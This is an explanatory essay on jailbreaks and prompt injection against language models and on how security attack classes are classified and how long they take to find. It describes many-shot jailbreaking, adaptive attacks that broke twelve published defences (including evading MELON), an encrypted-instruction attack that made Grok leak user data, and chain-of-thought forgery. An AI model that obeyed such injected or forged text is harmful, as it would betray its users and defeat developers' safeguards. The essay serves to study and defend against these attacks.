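*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injection by who is acting against whom. In a jailbreak, the user tries to defeat the model developer's intentions, usually to obtain harmful content. In prompt injection, a third party tries to defeat the user's intentions, for example to steal private data or delete files. An attacker can combine the two, but prompt injection breaks the assumption that a model won't treat data as instructions, while jailbreaks break the assumption that a model trained to refuse a request will refuse it however someone phrases it.

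Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, users found they could get around its restrictions by describing a fictional situation in which it had none, or by asking it to simulate a "developer mode". Researchers later adapted the gradient searches that had worked on images. One such method looks for a string of about 20 tokens that makes the model more likely to comply when added to a harmful request. It runs for 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 in all. According to Nasr and colleagues, skilled people working by trial and error routinely do better than these automated searches, whereas the searches were far better than people at attacking image classifiers.

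### Many-shot jailbreaking

A model's context window is the amount of text it can process at once. At the start of 2023 this was about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. By April 2024 some models could take a million or more, according to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024).

Longer context windows are useful partly because of in-context learning, in which a model can pick up a pattern from several examples in a prompt and continue it without any change to its weights. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues turned this ability into an attack. Their prompt contains an invented conversation in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, followed by the question the attacker wants answered. The team used a model that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests to generate hundreds of these question-and-answer examples, called shots, then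 shuffled them and sent them as a single message.

On Claude 2.0, Anthropic's model at the time, the attack never worked with 5 shots but worked consistently with 256. For requests about topics such as weapons and disinformation, the rate of harmful answers had not levelled off even with the longest prompts, which had nearly 70,000 tokens. In a separate test with yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits, about 128 shots were enough for every model tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 2.

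The attacker does not need examples on the same subject as the final question. When that question concerned deception, examples from all the other categories worked as well as examples about deception, while examples only about discrimination failed. Variety seems to matter because it shows the model a general pattern of compliance. An attacker who lacks dangerous information can therefore use the method to ask for it.

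Anil and colleagues found that the attack improved with the number of shots *n* according to a power law:

average of −log P(harmful answer after *n* shots) = *C* × *n*⁻ᵅ + *K*

The left side is zero if the harmful answer is certain and grows as the answer becomes less likely. *C* sets the starting level, *α* sets how quickly the model learns from the examples, and *K* is a floor that adding shots cannot lower. If *K* is zero, the relation is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, and *α* is how steeply it falls.

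For illustration, suppose that *C* is 8, *α* is 0.5 and *K* is 0:

| Shots | −log P | Probability of the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 16 | 2 | 14% |
| 64 | 1 | 37% |
| 256 | 0.5 | 61% |

A tester who tried a one-shot prompt a few hundred times would probably see no harmful answers. Anil and colleagues measured the probability of a harmful answer directly, so they could detect the trend while successes were still rare and predict the prompt length the attack would need.

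Harmless tasks, including trivia, logic and common-sense questions, followed the same kind of curve. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family also learned faster from examples, so they needed fewer shots to jailbreak. This suggests that the attack is ordinary in-context learning from harmful examples, although similar curves could have different causes. If this explanation is right, developers will find it hard to remove the attack without damaging an ability users want.

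### Why fine-tuning only delayed the attack

Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, is the usual way to teach a model to refuse. Anil and colleagues tested ordinary safety training and also trained models to give harmless answers to many-shot prompts. Both kinds of training raised *C*, which made a harmful answer less probable at any given number of shots. But *α* hardly changed, so adding more shots still raised that probability. In the example above, doubling *C* to 16 would increase the number of shots needed to reach a probability of 37% from 64 to 256.

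Anil and colleagues acknowledge that this could be good enough if the required prompt no longer fitted in the context window. But they also found that combining the attack with another jailbreak reduced the number of shots it needed. The special training used attacks of at most 10 shots, and the tests of supervised fine-tuning went up to 30, so the experiments don't show whether training on much longer attacks would work better.

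Changing the prompt worked better in one case, when the team added text before and after the incoming message warning the model against being jailbroken. On questions about deception with 205 shots, the warnings cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. Adding examples of refusals at the start of the prompt reduced it only to 54%. The team had not yet measured how much the warnings interfered with legitimate requests. Anthropic said it was watching for variations of the attack that might evade its defences.

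Two groups had already published a short version of the attack in 2023, using only a few examples, and Anil and colleagues found that existing safety training was adequate against it. A theoretical paper from the same year argued that, under certain assumptions about how models use their context, a long enough prompt could elicit any behaviour a model is capable of. Longer context windows made such an attack practical. Anthropic told other developers about the long version before publishing it, and cited the short version as one reason to expect that somebody else would soon find the long one.

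### Twelve defences against stronger attackers

Developers have proposed many defences against both kinds of attack, and often tested them on fixed collections of known attack prompts. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve of these defences with attacks adapted to each one, as Tramèr and colleagues had done for image classifiers five years earlier. In their automated attacks, a program proposed a prompt, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. They also held an online competition with more than 500 participants.

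Most of the twelve defences had originally reported success rates near zero for attackers. The adaptive attacks did far better:

| Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | uses markers to set trusted text apart | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | above 95% |
| RPO | adds a protective prompt found by automated search | 98% |
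| Circuit Breakers | trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | trains the model on attacks | every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | use a separate model to detect attacks | above 90% |
| PIGuard | uses a separate model to detect attacks | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | every case tested |
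| MELON | runs the model a second time with a different request | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

The two defences that emphasise the user's request failed because an attacker does not have to contradict it, and could instead present the harmful action as a step the assistant had to complete first. MetaSecAlign had let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks, but an adaptive search in the same test environment produced attacks that succeeded against it 96% of the time. Detectors had trouble with text that did not look harmful out of context, such as a note about a company's filing policy.

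MELON runs the model a second time, replacing the user's request with one to summarise the material that the assistant has read. If the model tries to take the same action again, the action must have come from the material, since the user's request has gone. The attack got around this by telling the model to behave normally if it was only summarising.

People were still the best attackers. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded every time. The researchers did not tightly limit computing power, and in some tests they gave the attacker the detector's confidence scores, which real attackers may not have. The results therefore show that these defences can be broken, but they don't measure how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against less skilled attackers.

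### Measured rates in late 2026

Current models resist known injections much better. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports results on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, made up of 1,804 attacks that people devised in public competitions. Attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15. With 15 attempts, the lowest rate for another developer's model was 9.2%, for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most other models were between 24% and 53%.

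The card also reports a harder test on coding tasks. Gray Swan trained an attacking program on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against the newer ones. Some tests added probes, which check incoming material for injected instructions before the model acts on it.

| Model, with reasoning on | Benchmark success with 15 attempts | Trained attacker: successful attempts | Scenarios broken at least once | Scenarios broken with probes on |
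|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 did best of the three on the benchmark, but Opus 5 was clearly better against the trained attacker. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, did better still, with 7 scenarios broken without probes. A customer who relied on the benchmark alone could pick the wrong model for coding. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of attacks can give a false sense of security.

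Anthropic describes the trained attacker's conditions as deliberately generous, since real attackers usually don't know the exact setting in which a model will work, and repeated failures may give them away. This is reasonable for attacks on a single target, but Anthropic also notes that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes and, at a success rate of 0.1%, would still compromise about one of them.

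OpenAI's results show a similar gap between easier and harder cases. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, so roughly one indirect attack in 35 succeeded. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) had reported that the company's latest models scored too well on the commonly used robustness tests for the results to be informative. OpenAI therefore trained another model to look for new attacks.

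### Limiting what an injected instruction can do

In the NCSC article, David C writes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and advises developers to be wary of any product that promises to stop it. Blocking particular phrases doesn't work because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. David C instead recommends ordinary software controls on what the model can do, so that a successful injection causes little harm. For example, a model reading text from some party should have no more privileges than that party, so an assistant that reads emails from strangers would have no access to tools that a stranger should not control. If an organisation cannot accept the remaining risk, David C suggests that it may have to do the job without a language model.

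Other designs try to restore the separation between instructions and data outside the model. David C cites a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zürich as one of the first major publications on this approach. In such a design, one model sees only the user's request and writes a plan. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material and extracts the values the plan needs. An ordinary program then carries out the plan.

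This design is the closest counterpart to a parameterised query, because the steps are fixed before the untrusted text arrives. If a user asks an assistant to pay an invoice, an instruction hidden in the invoice cannot add a step that forwards the user's emails. It can still make the second model report the wrong account number, so the program also needs rules about which payments to allow. The design is least suited to tasks where the data must determine the steps, such as doing whatever an email asks. Parameterised queries had a similar limit in Bugzilla, where users needed to supply whole search conditions.

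Separating data from instructions does little against jailbreaks, because the request comes from the user and the answer itself is often harmful. Developers therefore add classifiers that block dangerous requests even if the model would comply. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. It judged its cybersecurity safeguards for the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5 "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break.

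## What makes a failure a new class rather than a new instance?

Many-shot jailbreaking is hard to classify. It extends an earlier attack that used only a few examples, but it got past safety training that was adequate against the short version. People who call an attack new may mean any of four things:

- **Assumption:** it breaks an assumption that nobody had questioned.
- **Coverage:** existing tests and fixes do not detect or stop it.
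- **Further instances:** once people know about it, they find many more attacks like it.
- **Root cause:** it depends on a different underlying fault from earlier attacks.

These criteria often conflict. Rowhammer had its own physical cause and led to a long series of attacks, but researchers had already shown in 2003 that memory errors could break security. Differential cryptanalysis was new to the public in 1990, but IBM's designers had known about it for at least sixteen years, so whether a class is new also depends on whose assumptions are considered.

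Getting past an existing defence is not enough to make an attack a new class. The attack through number fields that Forristal described got past a defence that doubled quote marks, but it was still SQL injection. Further instances are better evidence of a new class, but they take time to appear. Canella, Khasawneh and Gruss (2020) report in *The Evolution of Transient-Execution Attacks* that researchers at first expected more variants of Spectre but thought Meltdown was a one-off. The Foreshadow attack then showed that other faults of the same kind as Meltdown existed.

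Root cause might settle the question if everyone identified it the same way. People have tried to sort flaws by cause since the 1970s.

### Taxonomies of security flaws

One early project, Protection Analysis, collected more than 100 errors from six operating systems. Its researchers started with ten categories and later merged them into four. They hoped to automate the search for flaws, but this proved too difficult. Another project, RISOS, used seven categories.

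*A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* (Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, 1994) sorts 50 published flaws by how each entered the system, when it entered, and where it was. It classifies Thompson's compiler backdoor mainly as a self-copying Trojan horse, a program that secretly misuses its user's privileges. It lists the backdoor as entering during development, in the machine code rather than the source, and as located in an ordinary utility program.

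Landwehr and colleagues wrote that a taxonomy "implicitly embodies a theory of the universe" it describes. For example, they acknowledged that failing to check a user's identity could count as a validation error (a failure to check what a program receives), but they gave it a separate category because there were so many cases.

Spectre could have been filed under a heading from 1994, since two of the 50 flaws were timing channels, but that heading would not have led a tester to examine branch predictors.

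Bishop and Bailey (1996), in *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies*, wanted every vulnerability to belong to one category, just as each species has one place in biological classification. They examined three schemes, including the two from the 1970s, and showed that the same flaw could fit several categories in each. Under RISOS, for example, a buffer overflow is both a failure to validate input fully and a violation of a limit.

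Software buyers had a reason to want a standard list of flaw types. *The Case for Common Flaw Enumeration* (2005) observed that more and more organisations wanted assurance that their software was free of "known types of security flaws". Such assurance depends on how current the list is. *A Software Flaw Taxonomy* said that the existing taxonomies were "sadly out-of-date" and did not adequately represent the flaws in modern software.

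The standard list today, MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), arranges weaknesses in a tree, with abstract types above more specific ones. MITRE added an entry for prompt injection in November 2024, as a kind of command injection. However, that entry, *CWE-1427*, warns that indirect prompt injection and jailbreaking may have a different root cause and need a different entry.

The entry also rates cleaning the user's input as highly effective. That works for its example, a program that expects only a catalogue number and can reject anything else, but an assistant that reads emails has to accept ordinary sentences. MITRE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, an experimental page that links weaknesses to defences, lists no countermeasures.

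Bishop and Bailey's problem remains. In November 2026, a record in GCVE's database listed one flaw in Kiro, Amazon's AI coding service, as both operating-system command injection and prompt injection. An attacker could run commands in a customer's workspace by crafting text that the AI agent repeated. Both labels are reasonable, because prompt injection describes how the attack reached the system and command injection what it did there.

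### Weird machines

Another approach focuses less on the original mistake than on what an attacker can do afterwards. In 2011 Sergey Bratus and colleagues described exploitation as programming a "weird machine", a computer that the designers did not know they had built. Thomas Dullien, who had worked on the Rowhammer attack on page tables, formally defined the idea in 2017.

Dullien starts with the machine the programmer intended. A login program, for example, might have four states: waiting for a name, waiting for a password, logged in and refused. The real computer's memory can hold far more combinations of values. Some represent one of the four intended states, and others occur briefly as the program moves between them. The rest are weird states, which correspond to nothing in the design.

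A vulnerability lets an attacker put the computer into a weird state. The program's instructions keep running, but on data the programmer never expected, and each step leads to another weird state. The existing code works as the instruction set of an unintended computer, and the attacker's input is the program. In return-oriented programming, the gadgets are the instructions and the list of addresses on the stack is the program. On this view, return-into-libc is another way to program much the same machine.

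Dullien also showed that a programmer can sometimes write software that an attacker cannot usefully program. He compared two versions of a small program that stores secrets and releases each one only to someone who gives its password. An attacker who could flip any one bit in memory once could exploit the version that stored its data as a linked list, in which each item holds the address of the next. He proved that the same attacker gained no meaningful advantage against the version that used a plain array.

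The theory is mainly about corrupted memory. It does not cover side channels or problems present by design, so it is little help in classifying Spectre or prompt injection.

### A classification that led to new attacks

Classification was more useful for finding attacks on processors. *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (Canella, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2018) sorted Spectre, Meltdown and related attacks by what makes the processor run instructions that it later discards. The cause is a wrong prediction in Spectre attacks and an error handled too late in Meltdown attacks.

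They then divided Spectre attacks by which predictor the attacker misleads and how. The attacker can train the predictor from inside the victim program or from another program, using either the target branch or a different branch that the predictor confuses with it. This gives four combinations for each predictor. They divided Meltdown attacks by the type of error and, for errors in memory access, by which permission the processor ignored.

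The resulting tree had branches that nobody had tested. Canella and colleagues tried them and found six overlooked attacks: two forms of Meltdown and four ways to mislead predictors. They also moved Spectre 1.2 to the Meltdown side, because an error caused it. Such corrections have practical value because a manufacturer can block Meltdown by having the processor substitute a dummy value for the forbidden data, whereas Spectre needs coordinated changes to hardware and software.

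Xiao, Zhang and Teodorescu (2019), in *SPEECHMINER*, later ran automated tests on nine types of processor. They confirmed both new forms of Meltdown, but also found leaks where the earlier team had seen none:

| What the processor should have enforced | Canella and colleagues | Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Memory protection keys, which let a program restrict access to its own memory | leak on Intel | leak on the one machine that could run the test |
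| An instruction that checks array bounds | leak on Intel and AMD | leak on all nine machines |
| A ban on the kernel reading ordinary programs' memory | no leak | leak on all six machines that could run the test |
| The limits of a memory segment | no leak | leak on AMD only |

Canella and colleagues had warned that their failed experiments did not prove these attacks impossible. The classification was good for identifying attacks to try, but a failed attempt was weak evidence that a branch contained no working attacks. *Survey of Transient Execution Attacks* (Xiong, 2020) also assessed potential new attacks derived from a classification.

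A classification of known causes helps less when the cause is unknown. *Analyzing and Exploiting Branch Mispredictions in Microcode* (Mosier, Nemati and colleagues, 2025) studied complex instructions that Intel processors carry out by running small internal programs called microcode. These programs contain branches, which the processor also predicts. On the processors tested, it always predicted that a conditional branch in microcode would not be taken.

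Mosier and colleagues concluded that several attacks filed under Spectre or Meltdown came from these wrong guesses on some Intel processors. One was the attack on the array-bounds instruction, which Canella and colleagues had attributed to late error handling. Mosier and colleagues reclassified it on those processors as part of a new class, which they called µSpectre. Looking for the same cause elsewhere also led them to two new vulnerabilities. As a fix, they proposed changing the microcode so that sensitive values become zero after a wrong guess.

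### Two proposed causes of jailbreaks

In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can make these aims conflict. For example, a prompt may include a harmless-looking instruction about how the answer should begin, and after that opening it is harder for the model to refuse.

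The other is mismatched generalisation. A model learns many languages, formats and codes from its initial training, but its safety training covers far fewer. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) gives the example of a request in Base64, a standard way to write data as letters and digits. The model can read the request but may fail to refuse it, even if it would refuse the same request in plain English.

Researchers still use this division. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) used mismatched generalisation to predict that attacks a model resists separately could succeed when combined, and reported experiments that supported this. But *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two causes a hypothesis and says the specific reasons for these failures are still poorly understood.

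The two categories are also so broad that hardly any jailbreak would count as new. Many-shot jailbreaking, for example, fits both, because the invented answers encourage the model to comply and safety training probably included few prompts like it.

### Three comparisons

The four criteria give mixed answers when applied to attacks that resemble older ones:

| Comparison | New assumption broken? | Escaped earlier tests or fixes? | Many further instances? | Distinct root cause? |
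|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return-oriented programming and return-into-libc | Partly: removing functions would limit attackers | Yes: removing functions did not stop it | Yes: other processors and versions without return instructions | No: both reuse existing code |
| Many-shot and few-shot jailbreaking | Partly: safety at short lengths would carry over to long ones | Yes: training that handled short prompts | Unclear | Probably not: both use in-context learning |
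| Prompt injection and SQL injection | No: both break the assumption that a user's text stays data | Yes: parameterised queries have no direct equivalent | Yes: web pages, emails and images | Disputed |

Shacham subtitled his 2007 paper "Return-into-libc without function calls", presenting his attack as a form of the older one. That accurately describes the cause. But an engineer deciding whether to remove functions from a library needed to know that removing them would not stop the new form.

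Whether prompt injection is a new class depends on how broadly its root cause is described. It shares a broad cause with SQL injection, which is that a program passes untrusted text to something that may treat it as a command. Prompt injection is a new class if the cause also includes the lack of any firm boundary between commands and data. This narrower description is more useful to a developer because it explains why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over.

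All three newer attacks escaped some earlier test or fix, but not every one: address randomisation, for instance, hinders both kinds of code reuse.

### Two attacks presented as new in 2026

SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (August 2026) reported an attack in which an assistant decrypts and follows encrypted instructions on a web page. Rony Utevsky of the security company Adversa used it to make xAI's assistant Grok send out users' private data. The researchers believe safety filters miss the instructions because the filters scan the text without decrypting it.

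This is an instance of indirect prompt injection, since the assistant still obeys text from a stranger's page. Using a code to get past safety measures was not new either, as the Base64 example shows. The attack got past a particular defence, a filter that can interpret fewer kinds of text than the model can. A developer who had tested that filter only on readable text would have learned something important from the attack, even though it is not a new class.

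The other attack, chain-of-thought forgery, uses text that imitates a model's reasoning so that the model treats it as trustworthy. James (2026), in *AI researchers trick chatbots into sharing how to make cocaine*, reports the researchers' explanation that models assign authority to a prompt based on how it sounds rather than where it comes from.

Forged reasoning has a somewhat better claim to be a new class. It exploits reasoning written out as text, which earlier models did not routinely produce before answering. However, many-shot jailbreaking had already used invented answers from an assistant, and one of the first prompt injections had imitated a finished translation. Forged reasoning is another instance if the existing class is defined as "text that a model mistakes for its own", but not if it is defined as "forged answers", and a test suite built on that narrower definition would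 miss it.

Whether an attack is new therefore depends on how coarsely people describe earlier failures. The claim that no test covered it also depends on the level of description, and means little unless people specify the test, its inputs and what counted as a failure. For example, before many-shot jailbreaking appeared, it would have been false to say that no test covered jailbreaks, but a developer told that the tests stopped at ten examples would have known what to try next.

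## How long do attack classes go unnoticed?

Nobody can test for an attack class until someone has thought of it. One measure of how long this takes is the lag between the first wide deployment of the feature that makes the attacks possible and the first public description of the class. Both dates can be disputed.

How long an attack class went unnoticed depends on what counts as the first description of it. *Reaction to New Security Threat Class* (Elovici and Rokach, 2014) dates the first report of SQL injection to 1996 in its text and 1998 in its table, and cites Forristal's article for both. For phishing, which tricks people into revealing passwords, the dates are 1996 in the text and 1987 in the table.

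The start date is uncertain because vulnerable features spread gradually. The researchers who discovered Meltdown and Spectre report on their website, *Meltdown and Spectre*, that Meltdown potentially affects nearly every Intel processor since 1995, although they had confirmed it only on generations going back to 2011. In *RowHammer*, Kim, Daly and colleagues (2016) found that the earliest vulnerable memory modules were made in 2010, but 2012 was the first year from which every module they tested was vulnerable.

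### DNS cache poisoning, padding oracles and dependency confusion

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. A DNS server keeps recent answers in a cache. In cache poisoning, an attacker gets the server to accept a false answer, which it then gives to everyone who asks for that name.

This was especially serious in the 1980s and early 1990s because popular Unix programs for remote login trusted certain computers by name. These programs looked up the name for the caller's address, but whoever ran the caller's network controlled that record and could enter a trusted name. Researchers at Berkeley proposed also looking up the returned name to check that it led back to the same address. An attacker could defeat this check by poisoning the cache with a false answer to the second lookup.

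According to the Internet Society's *DNSSEC History Project*, the Berkeley group had known of cache poisoning since 1989. Steven Bellovin of AT&T Bell Labs found it independently and wrote a paper in 1993, but held it back for fear of helping attackers. In early 1995 he came across a copy on a convicted computer criminal's public file server, so he published it. Bellovin's *Using the Domain Name System for System Break-ins* credits Paul Mockapetris, who designed DNS, with noticing the underlying weakness first.

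A weakness in DNS was still exploitable 13 years after it was published. A DNS server matches each reply to its query by a number with 65,536 possible values. In *DNS and BIND Security Issues*, Vixie (1995) warned that attackers could try them all, under the heading "What We Cannot Fix". Bellovin recalled the passage on a mailing list in July 2008. That summer, Dan Kaminsky showed how to make a server send a long series of queries, giving the attacker a new chance to guess with each one. If an attacker can send 100 forged replies per query and only the number is unpredictable, about 450 queries give an even chance of success.

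Padding oracle attacks exploit error messages. Many protocols encrypt messages in blocks using CBC, which XORs each block of the message with the previous encrypted block before encrypting it. The sender fills up the last block with padding in a fixed format, commonly one byte of value 1, two bytes of value 2, and so on. The receiver checks the padding after decryption and often reports an error if it is wrong. In 2002, Vaudenay's *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* showed that this error report is a side channel that can reveal the message.

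Suppose an attacker has intercepted a block and wants its last byte, *p*. Let *c* be the last byte of the encrypted block before it. The attacker replaces *c* with a guess *g* and sends both blocks to the receiver, who obtains *p* XOR *c* XOR *g*. If the receiver accepts the padding, this value is almost certainly 1, so:

*p* = *c* XOR *g* XOR 1

The attacker needs at most 256 guesses for each byte and can work backwards through the block in the same way, even if the cipher itself is strong.

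Dependency confusion is more recent. Programmers build software from packages that a tool downloads by name, and many companies keep some packages in a private registry. In February 2021 Alex Birsan reported that an attacker could publish a package with the same name in the public registry. As Packagist's *Preventing Dependency Confusion in PHP with Composer* explains, companies' tools installed the public package if it had a higher version number. Birsan ran code inside Apple, Microsoft and dozens of other companies this way and earned over $130,000 in rewards, according to Willison (2021), in *10th February 2021*. Before Birsan showed that this was a class of attack, a 2020 entry in the CVE list, the standard catalogue of individual vulnerabilities, had already described the behaviour in the Python tool pip (CVE-2018-20225), with a note that it was intended.

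### Lags for twelve classes

The lags below are differences between calendar years. Several start dates are estimates, including those for private registries and database-backed websites. The lag for return-oriented programming is counted from when the defence it overcame appeared, because attackers had little use for the technique before then.

| Attack class | Enabling feature | In wide use | Publicly described | Lag in years | Main cause of delay | Source |
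|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential cryptanalysis | standard block cipher (DES) | 1977 | 1990 | 13 | known in secret | Biham and Shamir |
| DNS cache poisoning | shared DNS caches | 1983 (specification) | 1995 | 12 | known in secret | Internet Society |
| Spectre and Meltdown | speculative execution | 1995 | 2018 | 23 | conditions matured late | *Meltdown and Spectre* |
| Padding oracles | CBC encryption in web traffic | 1995 | 2002 | 7 | idea missing | Vaudenay |
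| SQL injection | database-backed websites | about 1996 | 1998 | 2 | idea missing | Forristal |
| Cross-site scripting | scripts in web pages | 1996 | 2000 | 4 | idea missing | CERT |
| Return-oriented programming | non-executable memory | 2004 | 2007 | 3 | warning not followed up | Shacham |
| Rowhammer | dense DRAM | 2010 | 2014 | 4 | treated as a reliability matter | Kim and colleagues |
| Adversarial examples in images | deep image classifiers | 2012 | 2013 | 1 | conditions matured late | Szegedy and colleagues |
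| Dependency confusion | private package registries | about 2015 | 2021 | 6 | idea missing | Willison |
| Prompt injection | instruction-following language models | 2020 | 2022 | 2 | idea missing | Preamble |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | long context windows | 2023 | 2024 | 1 | conditions matured late | Anil and colleagues |

The median lag is 4 years, the mean is 6.5, and the range is 1 to 23. The disputed dates have little effect on the median, which falls to 3 if the end dates move back to the forum attacks of 1996, the code-reuse attacks of 1997, an earlier version of Vaudenay's paper that probably dates from 2001, and the short jailbreaks of 2023. The lags in individual rows are less certain. The DNS lag would be shorter if it started when most networks had adopted DNS, and so might the SQL injection lag, since Forristal told Kerner that few websites used full SQL Server databases even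 in the late 1990s.

People also need time to react once a class is public. Elovici and Rokach searched publications from 1990 to 2012 for five kinds of threat and found that scientific papers usually appeared within about a year, while patents took longer. They infer that users may have no effective product for two to three years. The first patent application on SQL injection came six years after Forristal's article, but patents are a poor measure of protection, because that article had already included a free remedy.

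### Why the delays happened

In five of the twelve cases, the attack seems to have gone unnoticed mainly because nobody had thought of it. A strict count would include only SQL injection, because the other four had forerunners. Daniel Bleichenbacher had used padding error messages to attack RSA encryption in 1998, script injection on forums was several years old when CERT issued its warning, the pip entry preceded Birsan's report, and prompt injection resembles SQL injection closely enough to be named after it.

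The strict count probably goes too far, since it is easy to find forerunners in hindsight. Someone who knew about SQL injection in 2020 would not necessarily have thought of trying a similar attack on a language model. But the longest lag in this group is 7 years, and the three longest lags in the table have other main causes.

Two of those three delays involved secrecy, but secrecy explains only part of each. IBM and the NSA kept quiet about differential cryptanalysis, but public cryptographers also took thirteen years to think of it themselves. The Berkeley group knew of the DNS attack six years after the specification, and it was published another six years later.

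Spectre and Meltdown had the longest lag, which is also the hardest to classify. Fogh's explanation is that earlier research had made the flaws ripe for discovery. This fits his own experience, since he had reached the same results as Daniel Gruss of the Graz team several times before Meltdown. In 2015, for example, Gruss announced that he could flip bits from JavaScript, and Fogh worked out how the evening before Gruss published the method.

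However, the main techniques for timing the cache existed by 2005, and the remaining work did not require a large laboratory. Fogh did much of his work in hotel rooms and in the evenings. Jann Horn tested some of his ideas on a computer borrowed from a colleague, according to Fortune (2018). The wait for the right technical conditions therefore explains the first ten years better than the next twelve, when it probably mattered more that few people were looking.

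Rowhammer is the only class in the table that went unrecognized mainly because engineers treated it as a reliability problem, but the same mistake is common with individual flaws. *Security impact ratings considered harmful* (Arnold, Abbott et al., 2009) studied 218 Linux kernel vulnerabilities and found that developers had fixed 56 of them as ordinary bugs more than two weeks before anyone identified them as security flaws. The paper also describes a 2001 bug in sudo, a program that grants administrator powers, which overwrote one byte of memory with zero and immediately restored it. A security expert thought an exploit highly unlikely, but one was public within nine months.

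Return-oriented programming is the clearest case of a published warning that others did not follow up. But ignoring a warning can be reasonable when the danger is hard to remove, as it was with Vixie's warning about DNS. Engineers knew by the mid-1990s that digital signatures would protect DNS, but signatures required more processing and larger messages, and they were subject to patents and US export controls.

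### Are the lags getting shorter?

The six features in the table that date from before 2000 have a median lag of 9.5 years, compared with 2.5 years for the six later ones. But newer features can appear in such a table only if someone found the attack quickly, since a feature introduced in 2020 cannot yet have a lag of ten years. Lags would therefore seem to fall even if attacks were not being found any faster.

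For example, suppose that lags have always followed an exponential distribution with a true average of 8 years. If a group of features is *c* years old, the classes found so far will have an average lag of:

8 − *c* / (*e*^(*c*/8) − 1)

This gives 7.3 years for 30-year-old features and 1.8 years for 4-year-old features. The apparent improvement would come entirely from the shorter time available for discovery.

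The large quantitative studies cover individual flaws rather than classes, but they have the same difficulty. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, analysed about 124,000 Linux kernel bugs and found a mean lifetime of 2.1 years and a median of 0.7. The average fell from 9.9 years for bugs introduced in 2010 to 0.8 for those introduced in 2022. Qu points out that recent bugs have not had time to reach long lifetimes, and prefers to compare the share found within a year, which rose from 0% to 69%.

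That comparison is better but still biased, because it leaves out the 2022 bugs that nobody has found yet. The 0% is also suspicious. Qu relied on a label that links each fix to the change that caused the bug, and developers probably did not use it routinely in the early 2010s, so quick fixes from that period would be missing from the data. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025) reports that developers now correct faulty security fixes sooner, which could have the same explanation.

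Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, found the opposite trend. They estimated the lifetimes of more than 5,000 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects. The average was about four years, and it rose by about 43 days per year. They grouped vulnerabilities by the year they were fixed, whereas Qu grouped bugs by the year they were introduced. Grouping by fix year tends to make lifetimes rise as a project ages, because a three-year-old project cannot contain a ten-year-old flaw, so neither trend shows whether people are finding flaws faster.

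Alexopoulos and colleagues also found that flaws' lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, so a flaw's chance of being fixed in the next year hardly depends on how long it has already survived. At the average lifetime they found, that chance is about 22%. If attack classes behave similarly, which nobody has shown, ten years without the discovery of a new class would be little reason to expect another year without one.

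Even so, some lags have probably become shorter. More people look for attacks, companies pay for them, and researchers can get ideas for new attacks from each published class. Attacks on language models are also unusually easy to try, since anyone with access can type a sentence and see what happens. This probably helps explain the short lags for prompt injection and many-shot jailbreaking. But instruction-following models have been in wide use for only about six years, so any class that takes ten years to find would not have been found yet.

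### Classes that nobody has found

Every table of lags leaves out the attack classes that nobody has discovered. Each of these has gone unnoticed for as long as the feature that enables it has been in use, and its lag is still growing, so including them would usually raise the average. Statisticians can correct for unfinished waits when they know how many cases are still waiting, as in a medical trial where some patients have not yet recovered, but nobody knows how many attack classes remain undiscovered.

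The choice of cases can also bias the average lag upwards. Attack classes often become famous because they surprised people after years of apparent safety. Designers sometimes foresee an attack before they release a product, but histories of security rarely include these cases. A complete list would add some lags of zero and some very long ones, in unknown proportions.

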